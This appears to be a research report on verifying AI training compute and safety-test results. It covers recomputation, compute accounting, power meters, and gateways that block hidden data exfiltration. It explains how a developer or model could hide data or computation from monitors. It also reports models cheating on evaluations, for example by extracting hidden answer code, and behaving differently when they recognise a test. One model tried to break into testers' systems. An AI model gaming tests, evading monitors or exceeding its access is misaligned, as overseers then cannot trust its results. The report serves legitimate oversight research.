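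| Evidence | Who controls it | What it helps establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job logs | Developer, sometimes also the cloud provider | Accuracy of the chip-hours; identity, if the logs name the checkpoints | Jobs missing from the logs |
| Model settings and token counts | Developer | Accuracy of N and D | Stages of training that the developer left out |
| Cloud invoices | Cloud provider, with a copy at the developer | Accuracy of the chip-hours; completeness for that provider | Other providers, and what the chips were doing |
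| Power readings | Data centre operator or electricity company | Completeness for one site | Which model the power went to |
| Chip purchases | Chip maker, resellers and the buyer | Completeness, as a ceiling on what the owner could compute | Rented chips, and how the owner used its own |
| Outside estimates | Research groups | A rough check on accuracy | Anything the developer has not disclosed |

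Job logs are the most informative of these records, but the developer can usually edit them. They show which chips ran which job and when. If they also record the checkpoints that each job read and wrote, an attester can trace training from the first random weights to the last checkpoint. Comparing that checkpoint with the model on sale would then show whether the records describe the same model.

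Electricity use is harder to falsify because somebody else sells the electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 20,000 declared chips would need about 14 megawatts at full power, before cooling. The 12,500 undeclared ones would add almost 9 megawatts, which would be obvious on the meter only if they were in the same building. Power readings are weaker evidence of what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would probably be difficult to classify workloads from power use alone when a well-resourced state is trying to hide them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list as unsolved the closely related problem of predicting the best utilisation a given workload could achieve on a given cluster and how much power it would draw. They treat satellite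 images of data centres as weaker, supplementary evidence.

Purchase records can show that a small company could not have trained a very large model on its own chips, but they are much less informative about a large company. An owner of 50,000 H100s could repeat the training run in the worked example about ten times a year at 40% utilisation, so its purchase records would be consistent with almost any claim about a single model's training compute.

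Researchers without access to these records can still estimate training compute from what the developer publishes. When a developer does not state its utilisation, Epoch AI infers it from comparable models of the same period, and it sometimes has to guess the number format too. In one Epoch AI analysis of what drove the growth in training compute, only 22 models had a utilisation estimate. Such estimates are precise enough to identify a claim that is wrong by a factor of ten, but not to determine whether a model within a factor of two of a threshold is above or below it.

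Erben and colleagues also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. A better training method would produce the same pattern, so the pattern can justify an investigation but not a finding that compute was underreported. They also propose protected whistleblower channels, which address more directly whether the records are complete, since an employee may know about a job that appears in no log.

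None of this evidence keeps a certificate current by itself. The attester could ask for each later month's logs and invoices and check them for further training of the certified model.

### Cloud providers as attesters

A cloud provider holds the chips and records each customer's chip-hours for billing, so these records exist before anyone asks whether a training run crossed a compute threshold. Erben and colleagues think providers could also estimate the size of a training run from their metadata on customers' workloads.

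A provider can at most certify an upper limit on the compute a customer used. An H100 running at its full 16-bit rate would need about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, the American threshold. If a provider certifies that a customer used 20 million H100-hours in total, then no 16-bit training run on those chips crossed the threshold, regardless of the utilisation the customer reports. At the full 8-bit rate, reaching the threshold would take about 14 million hours.

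The training run in the worked example took 43.2 million chip-hours, so the ceiling would not show that it stayed below the threshold. The provider would also need to know the utilisation, which it often can't measure reliably because large customers tend to rent whole machines and run their own software. The ceiling is even less useful for the leading developers. A company that rents 100,000 H100s for a year pays for 876 million chip-hours, enough at full speed for 31 times the threshold. The invoice does not separate training from research experiments, serving users or idle time.

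The provider needs the developer's job logs to attribute the hours to a particular model. It would then be vouching for someone else's records, much as Wirecard's trustee did. Usage records signed by the chips might eventually reduce that dependence. An evaluator working inside the developer can also examine records that a provider never sees, as the nonprofit METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's compute data.

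If the 12,500 undeclared chips in the worked example belong to a rival cloud company, the first provider can truthfully certify every hour it sold, and its certificate will still omit those chips. Calculating a total requires collecting statements from all the providers, and even that total omits data centres that the developer owns. The Qingdao banks had the same problem. Compute accounting, which matches declared workloads against everything a known set of chips could have computed, also requires a complete list of chips to start with.

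Erben and colleagues expect some providers to resist doing this to protect their clients' confidentiality, and they consider it unclear whether the AI Act lets authorities demand the data. They suggest new legal frameworks or voluntary cooperation, and mention rules that would require cloud companies to identify customers with access to very large amounts of compute. A developer can remove part of the obstacle by consenting to the attester requesting the data directly from the provider.

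Some cloud providers are also not independent of the developers they supply. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all three sell computing power to the companies they invested in. A provider in this position would lose money if its customer got into trouble with a regulator. Its billing records are probably still reliable, because it wants to be paid for every hour, but its judgement about which hours counted as training deserves more suspicion.

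### DeepSeek's training costs

DeepSeek published an unusually detailed figure for the training of its V3 model, yet outsiders still disagreed about how to interpret it. The V3 technical report put the training at 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. The H800 is Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same peak rate for the arithmetic used in training. Assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the report calculated a cost of $5.576 million. It stated that this covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments.

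Many readers missed that qualification. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, news coverage often presented the figure as the full cost of matching American labs. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, although other factors may have contributed to the fall.

The figure is consistent with a rough calculation. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The main training stage took 2.664 million of the chip-hours, which implies 35% utilisation of the chips' 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, whose higher peak would put utilisation at about 17%. Neither utilisation is implausible. Anyone can download the model and confirm its size, but the token count and the chip-hours both come from DeepSeek.

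Critics attacked the figure mainly by citing how many chips they thought the company had. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it could not discuss because of American export controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but of several types from the H100's generation, and estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

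These estimates do not contradict DeepSeek's figure. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 chips for less than two months, which a company with 50,000 chips could easily have done. For the most part, one side was discussing the cost of one run and the other the cost of running a laboratory. It remained unclear how DeepSeek had used the other chips. The European rules would exclude compute used for experiments that DeepSeek abandoned, but include compute used to generate private training data for V3. DeepSeek's report does describe training V3 partly on the outputs of an internal R1 model.

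At the same efficiency, V3 would have needed another 5.3 million chip-hours to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A fleet of 50,000 such chips could supply that in under five days, so the number of chips could not establish whether V3 had reached the threshold.

In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that R1's additional training took 147,000 H800-hours and cost $294,000. That would be about 5% of the combined chip-time for V3 and R1, compared with the 20% that Erben and colleagues had cited from an outside estimate. Either the outside estimate was too high by a factor of four or more, or DeepSeek's figure leaves out work that the estimate included. Finding out which would require the job logs for the whole fleet and a second source to check them against, and DeepSeek has released neither.

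## Recomputing training runs and accounting for every chip

An attester with its own chips can check a developer's job logs by rerunning part of a declared training run and comparing the result with the developer's records, since the same code, data and starting weights should give the same result. But this can't reveal a run that is missing from the logs. To rule out such a run, the attester has to account for every chip that could have performed it, which is much harder.

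Most research on both methods concerns treaties between rival governments, each of which expects the other to cheat if it can. A company's customers or its own government could often accept simpler versions.

### Repeating a random sample

The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals during training and gives the attester a cryptographic commitment to each one. It also commits to the training code and to the data, in the order the model processed it. The attester then picks random segments of the run, each spanning the steps between two consecutive checkpoints, and the developer supplies the checkpoint at the start of each. The attester reruns those steps on machines it trusts and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The developer has to commit before the attester picks, because otherwise it could do honest work only for the chosen segments.

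Suppose that a share q of the segments are false. One segment picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − q, and k segments picked independently are all genuine with probability (1 − q)^k. The attester therefore finds at least one false segment with probability:

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

| Segments checked (k) | Detection if 1% are false | Detection if 0.1% are false |
| --- | --- | --- |
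| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The formula does not include the total number of segments. The attester therefore needs no more samples for a huge amount of computation than for a small one, as Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

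The computation needed to check a sample of segments depends on how long each segment is. If the developer divides the run of about 6.2×10^25 FLOP from the previous section into 10,000 segments, recomputing 300 of them, or 3% of the run, would take 1,000 H100s about 54 days. With a million segments, recomputing 300 would take about 13 hours. But shorter segments require storing more checkpoints. The model in that example has 4×10^11 parameters, so each checkpoint takes up at least 0.8 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A million checkpoints would need at least 800 petabytes of storage, compared with 8 petabytes for 10,000.

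Random sampling is weak against a developer that hides one long stretch of training by leaving out all its checkpoints. Only the segment that spans the gap is false, and a random sample of 300 out of 10,000 segments has a 3% chance of including it. The attester should therefore also recompute the segments in which the weights changed most. If the developer instead hid a little extra training in every segment, every segment would fail the check.

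### Rounding differences and forged records

Jia and colleagues proposed a version of this method, called "proof-of-learning", in 2021. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit applied the idea to rules on large training runs. Two honest parties often end up with different weights when they run the same training, and any such scheme has to account for this.

The differences come from rounding. A computer that keeps three digits can get either 100 or 101 when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Different types of GPU, the chips that do most AI training, add numbers in different orders. Over thousands of training steps, these small differences can grow and produce noticeably different models.

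Proof-of-learning accepted a recomputed checkpoint if it was close enough to the original. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites research from 2022 and 2023 showing that this tolerance made it possible to forge the records. A developer could pass the check without doing the training it declared.

Choi and colleagues responded in 2023 with an extra test. A model often does unusually well on examples it has just trained on, so the attester can check whether a checkpoint shows this effect for the declared data. Srivastava and colleagues write that the procedure withstands several known attacks, but that models may not always show the effect. The procedure also works only for supervised learning, in which each example comes with the right answer, so it would not cover the growing share of compute used for reinforcement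 learning. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed detecting data and code designed to fool recomputation as an open problem.

Srivastava and colleagues tried to remove the need for any tolerance. In their method, the developer trains at a higher precision than the finished model needs, such as 64 bits instead of 32, and rounds after each layer of the model. The GPUs' results differ only in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes the difference. Rounding fails when two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, as when 0.4999 rounds down to 0 and 0.5001 rounds up to 1. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded the values near a boundary, and the attester copies those decisions. Both should then get exactly the same weights and can compare short hashes of them.

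The hashes also help settle disputes. The developer arranges them in a Merkle tree, a structure in which one top hash depends on all the others. If the parties' top hashes differ, they can work down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about 14 steps for 10,000 checkpoints. A judge then needs to rerun only one segment.

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The weights matched exactly for every pairing of the three types of Nvidia GPU they used. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The attester had to correct only 20 to 25 rounding decisions per training step.

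It is unclear whether the method would work for a frontier model. The GPT-2 logs took up about 18 megabytes per 512-token step. At that rate, the 2.5×10^13 tokens in the worked example would require almost 900 petabytes, and a larger model would produce many more rounding decisions per token. Training at a higher precision would also lose much of the speed that developers gain from 16-bit and 8-bit formats. Srivastava and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work.

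Cankaya prefers to reproduce the original rounding errors. The developer records the type of chip, the software versions and how many inputs the chip processed together, so that another machine can repeat the additions in the same order. Cankaya has demonstrated this for generating text with a model of four billion parameters, but not for training.

### The unexplained remainder

Recomputation tests whether a compute certificate is accurate, but the certificate also has to be complete. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of large AI projects into four tasks: confirming that declared work took place as described, testing whether it followed the rules, ruling out undeclared work in known data centres, and ruling out hidden data centres. A cheat will exploit whichever task the attester does worst, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance of detection on that task.

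Attesters use compute accounting to look for undeclared work in known data centres. The attester starts with a register of chips, ideally one that inspectors have checked by counting the chips on site, and uses it to calculate the total chip-time available. The developer declares everything the chips did, including running experiments, answering users and standing idle. The attester recomputes a sample of the declared work to confirm how much chip-time it needed, then subtracts the confirmed chip-time from the total and has to treat the remainder as possible training.

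A small remainder can conceal a large model. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s can perform this much computation in 90 days:

100,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1×10^26 FLOP

If 5% of the chip-time is unexplained, the developer could have used it for about 1.5×10^25 FLOP of training. That is above the European threshold of 10^25 but well below the American one of 10^26. To rule out a hidden model above the European threshold, the attester would have to explain about 97% of the chip-time. The same percentage allows more hidden training in a larger fleet, and 5% of a million H100s over the same period would exceed the American threshold too.

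A developer could make its unaccounted-for chip time look smaller by claiming that declared workloads took longer than they did. The attester therefore needs to know how fast each workload should have run, which researchers cannot yet predict reliably. Baker and colleagues suggest also checking power meters and other sensors outside the chips, since undeclared work uses electricity too.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested how useful a power meter would be on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. Energy per operation ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, mainly because of the number format. It varied twofold even within one 16-bit format, depending largely on which numbers the chip multiplied. A developer could therefore do the declared work with less energy than the attester has to allow for, and use the difference for hidden work.

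The table gives the most work a chip could do undetected while its power reading stays normal, as a share of what it could do at full speed in the declared format. Each row adds an assumption to those above it.

| What the attester knows or assumes | Upper limit on hidden work |
| --- | --- |
| The declared work ran in the declared 16-bit format | 1.16 |
| The attester has recomputed the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
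| The hidden work resembles the parts of a language model used in the tests | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so it never drew as little power as a cold one | 0.059 |

The first limit is above 1 because hidden work could use a faster 8-bit format. These limits are worst cases that a real cheat might not reach. In a test of a real evasion, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. They also found that recomputation hardly helps unless the attester can observe the clock speed, and no method for doing so is ready for use.

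The study covered individual A100s, and Kimpson and colleagues give no figure for a whole data centre. If the lowest limit applied to 100,000 H100s, they could perform 4.5×10^25 FLOP of hidden work in 90 days, about three times the remainder calculated above. A power meter is therefore useful mainly alongside other evidence.

### Limiting what groups of chips can exchange

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical on chips the developer has declared for other work. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, whereas chips that answer users mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections to everything else.

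A rough calculation shows why this could work. If each chip in the group produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes up 200 bytes with its packaging, the group sends out about 51 megabytes a second, well under a limit of 100 megabytes a second. But for a model with 4×10^11 parameters, each exchange of corrections is 800 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. One exchange would take more than two hours at that limit, and ten thousand would take two and a half years. A group training on its own could perform only about 4×10^23 FLOP in 90 days.

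Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables but would not have to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think minor modifications to existing technology would probably be enough. The main weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Reinforcement learning is also a problem, because much of its computation goes into generating attempts at a task, which looks like ordinary use of the model.

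### Checking everything that leaves the building

A hidden training run is much less valuable if the developer cannot get the results out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway device that handles all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes the traffic and sends the attester only the hashes, while the developer stores the traffic. The attester can later pick hashes at random and require the developer to submit the matching traffic to a secure facility. Machines there recompute the model's answers from the users' requests and check that they match the answers in the submitted traffic.

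The developer might try to hide a message in normal traffic, so the gateway overwrites the parts of each network packet that a sender can choose freely, using random numbers to which both parties have contributed. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing cannot carry a message. Neither party has to trust the other's chips, because passive glass splitters copy the light signals and let each party check what the other's equipment is doing.

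*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, from the same 2026 machine-learning conference, proposes a similar check on outputs. The attester measures how well a permitted computation predicts each token the developer sends out, because better predictions leave less room for hidden information.

A developer could still hide data in a model's answers, because recomputation does not always reproduce them exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token could hide about 0.1 bits. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, that would be 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the developer controls every answer. Making answers exactly reproducible would largely prevent this, and Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek released software for this in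 April 2026, reportedly with little loss of speed. A developer could also send signals by faking hardware failures, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would transmit only about a kilobit a day.

The method works only if data can't leave except through the gateway. Guards and sensors would have to stop people from carrying storage devices out of the building and detect signals sent by radio or through power lines. Even then, the gateway would not prevent hidden computation. A secretly trained model could stay inside the building, although its answers to users would fail recomputation. Some results are also small enough to get through the gateway, since researchers could learn from a few bits which of several training methods worked best.

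Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway mainly for data centres that serve users. According to Cankaya, monitoring training would require either a perimeter around the whole training cluster or taps on the much faster connections inside it.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts adding comparatively little. Cankaya wants a complete verification system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has tested the full gateway in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans network packets at 100 gigabits a second, so the main uncertainty is probably whether the complete system can withstand a determined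 attack.

### A jointly trusted data centre

Recomputation requires confidential data, such as model weights and users' requests. The developer does not want to send these to the attester, and the attester cannot rely on a result from the developer's own machines. Researchers therefore propose a data centre that both parties can trust.

Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the attester supplies, secures and operates the computers, while the developer controls the space around them so it can search people as they leave and block unauthorised connections. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think such a facility, combined with special verification hardware in ordinary data centres, could be achieved within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

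Cankaya proposes putting a small facility inside the developer's data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the site. The facility might need only three server racks. The developer, the attester and a third party would each provide a set of machines, and each set would have different suppliers and software.

The attester uses a one-way link to send in the hashes it wants to check. The developer then supplies the matching data and any information the machines need to repeat the work. Each set of machines checks the data against the hashes, recomputes the result and tests whether the work followed the agreed rules. The output, which is either the hashes that passed or the hashes of the suspicious data, leaves the facility only if all the machines agree.

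The attester can believe the result because its own machines took part and because it received the hashes before choosing which ones to check. It may still need fast AI chips that it does not fully trust. Those chips receive the inputs but not the developer's claimed answer, so they cannot copy it. A much simpler device, which the attester trusts, compares the chips' answer with the developer's.

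The developer receives a copy of every signal that leaves the facility and can check that it contains only the agreed result. The developer also retransmits the signal on its own schedule, in case the attester's machines have hidden information in the timing. A machine could still reveal one bit of information by deliberately causing a disagreement, so Cankaya suggests agreeing in advance on how many such disagreements to tolerate before an investigation. Leaking even a few bits could matter, because the attester's machines would be handling the developer's most valuable secrets.

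Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. Engineers have built devices that measure a warhead and reveal only whether it passed, but according to Cankaya, three decades of work have not produced electronics that both sides can trust, except for extremely simple circuits. This is a good reason to let each party bring its own machines.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues recommend combining several methods so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four verification tasks.

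| Layer | Evidence it would provide | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what each chip ran | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips, with recomputation | Power use and other readings to compare with declared work | Unsolved measurement problems |
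| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Information from spying and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check it |

The three layers that depend on people could begin with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that determined cheats could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They base this assessment on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, not on trials of a working system.

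Extra layers help less if they share a weak point, just as extra attesters help less if they all work from the same records. Network taps and external sensors may both depend on the same trusted computers for analysis and the same guards to prevent tampering. An adversary that compromised the computers or the guards could defeat both layers at once, so six layers may provide less protection than six independent ones would.

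### Hidden sites, false alarms and secrecy

Compute accounting covers only the chips on the register. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped almost four million data-centre GPUs in 2023. If 1% of that number were missing from the register and all were H100s, the missing chips could perform about 1.2×10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of randomly selected chips from manufacture to destruction. This would work best for new chips. For chips already sold, the attester would have to rely more on sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

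False alarms could also discredit the system. If 0.1% of honest segments fail recomputation because of technical faults, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of containing at least one failure, by the same formula that gives the detection rate. The attester should first repeat the failed segment and ask for an explanation. If doubt remains, Baker and colleagues suggest focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. Cankaya wants the parties to test the equipment beforehand to learn which faults are common, and to agree on a procedure that ends with a finding of either error or malice. Without such a procedure, a cheat could dismiss every discovery as a malfunction.

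Governments may refuse to let a rival near their military or intelligence computers. Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty might have to cover even those computers, and propose automated checks that keep the data secret. They judge that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors' physical access can often make up for missing technology. This could allow an agreement to begin sooner, but governments would have to accept more intrusion. A developer that hires an attester voluntarily has an easier choice, since it can restrict by contract what the attester does with the information.

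A developer could also spread a training run over several sites. Suppose it has 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, and 5% of the chip-time at each is unexplained. In 90 days, the unexplained chip-time at one site would be enough for about 7.7×10^23 FLOP, far below the European threshold of 10^25, but the total for all 20 would be 1.5×10^25. Harack and colleagues assume that training across sites will become almost as efficient as training at one site, and conclude that verification has to include small data centres. Attesters would also have to add up the unexplained chip-time from all the sites, even if they worked for different companies or governments.

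## How a safety test result can differ from the model it describes

An outsider can often repeat a safety test in full, because running a model takes far less compute than training one. But the result also depends on choices about which version to test, what questions to ask, how to set up the tools, how to grade the answers and which scores to publish. The developer makes or influences most of these choices, and an attester without custody has to take something on trust at each step.

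| Step | Who usually controls it | What an outsider without custody takes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the checkpoint | Developer | Customers will get the same model |
| Writing the questions | Whoever wrote or commissioned the test | The developer has not trained the model on them |
| Prompts, tools and effort | Whoever runs the test, within the access and time the developer allows | The connection gives the model's full ability |
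| Grading | Whoever runs the test | In a review, the transcripts are genuine and complete |
| Selecting results | Developer, for its own tests | Nobody dropped an unfavourable run or version |
| Publication | Attester, often subject to the developer's approval | The published text omits nothing that would change the conclusion |

### Which model took the test

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. Meta advertised a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. But the score came from what Meta called an "experimental chat version", which differed from the model people could download.

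LMArena then tested the standard version, which ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have stated more clearly that it had customised the experimental version to please human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which contained long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. The drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard had similar scores.

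The votes were genuine, but they were for a different model from the one the result was taken to describe. Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. If so, every score in a table of results could be true even though no single model had achieved all of them.

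LMArena could settle the matter because anyone could download the standard version. But outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that the developer runs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) points out that nothing guarantees that the version on LMArena's leaderboard is the one the developer sells. Cryptographic methods could eventually prove that the two match.

A mismatch can be innocent, since developers often test a model before it is finished. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports tests of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, on a "near-final checkpoint". It describes that checkpoint's abilities as similar to the final model's but warns that the numbers are not exactly comparable with the release version's. Readers can allow for a disclosed difference, but only someone with both checkpoints can confirm that it is small.

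### Who has seen the questions

A model that has trained on a test's questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor's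 account, says they had signed confidentiality agreements and followed instructions not to email about the problems.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and the company had verbally agreed not to. But anyone who doubted that OpenAI kept its promise could not check from the score alone.

For the remaining 50 problems, Epoch AI planned to give OpenAI the questions without the solutions. This helps, but 50 problems is a small sample. If a model can solve 25% of them, chance alone could easily move its score by 12 percentage points in either direction. Even if both sets were equally difficult, the model would have to score about 13 points higher on the other 250 before the gap was convincing evidence of an unfair advantage. Comparing the two scores could reveal widespread memorisation but would probably miss a modest advantage. OpenAI could also have hired mathematicians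 to solve the 50 problems. A sealed test set, which no developer sees in advance, avoids this problem and the need to trust a developer's promise.

Developers can also train models on questions similar to those in a test. Companies that connect their own models to LMArena receive every prompt users send to those models. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of LMArena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment does not measure gains on the live leaderboard. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment still shows how much a model can gain from training on similar questions.

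### Prompts, tools and effort

The tester also has to draw out the model's abilities, a process researchers call elicitation. This includes writing the prompts, choosing the software through which the model uses tools, and deciding how much computation to allow for each task. If the tester does this poorly, a capable model can appear harmless in the results.

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Claude Mythos Preview could attack simulated computer networks, the results improved as the model generated more text. They were still improving at 100 million tokens, according to a blog's summary of AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). A test with a lower limit would have underestimated what the model could do for an attacker willing to pay for more tokens. On a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens,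 but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, so the test could not establish an upper limit on their abilities.

A single-attempt test can also understate what a user could achieve by retrying, since the user may need only one success. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one of every hundred independent attempts on average, the test will show a success rate of 1%, but someone who runs the model a hundred times has a 63% chance of at least one success.

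Settings can affect a model's behavior as well as its abilities. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited loopholes in their tasks slightly more often when set to reason for longer, though the size of the effect varied considerably between models.

An outside tester can choose its own prompts but depends on the developer for a suitable version of the model. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a remote connection. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version with fewer safeguards, the model's unedited written reasoning and a guide to setting up its coding software. The railfree version is useful because a refusal can otherwise be mistaken for inability. But METR still had to trust that neither version had a hidden restriction.

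### When the model recognises the test

Models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

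These figures probably overstate how often models notice a test unprompted, because Li and colleagues asked them directly. They also depend on the models having answered honestly, which nobody has tested. All the models rated real conversations with Claude as less test-like than real conversations with other models, so a different mix of transcripts could change the ranking.

Recognising a test affects a certificate only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how much models' own values biased their answers. Adding a sentence to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two experiments in which researchers edited models' written reasoning to add or remove thoughts about being tested. The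 edits changed how often models acted covertly in one experiment, but had little or no effect on open-weight models' answers in the other. The effect of recognising a test seems to depend on the model and the behaviour.

Even partial recognition of tests could distort a result considerably. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but in only 0.2% of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the test tasks, the tester will observe misbehaviour in 0.56% of them, just over a quarter of the rate in real tasks.

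Reading the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested will catch only some cases. In August 2026 the nonprofit Transluce reported that models behaved slightly differently depending on who they believed was asking, and gave more cautious answers to employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but this is no longer visible in newer ones, its leader Jacob Steinhardt told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

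*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Relying parties should want attesters to be free to decline in such cases, because a pass would have been more reassuring but less informative about the model.

### Grading the answers

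METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different results from the same runs. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

The model often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

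| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. Although METR ran its own test, it based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

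Cheating is common enough to affect other tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat in cyber tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% to 14.1% of 475 runs per model, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its counts as minimums because the AI monitor that searched the transcripts may have missed some attempts. Asking the models about their cheating was unreliable, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes any measurement of a model's abilities.

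In one case, AISI accidentally set up a task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. A spreadsheet of scores would have recorded only that the model failed the task.

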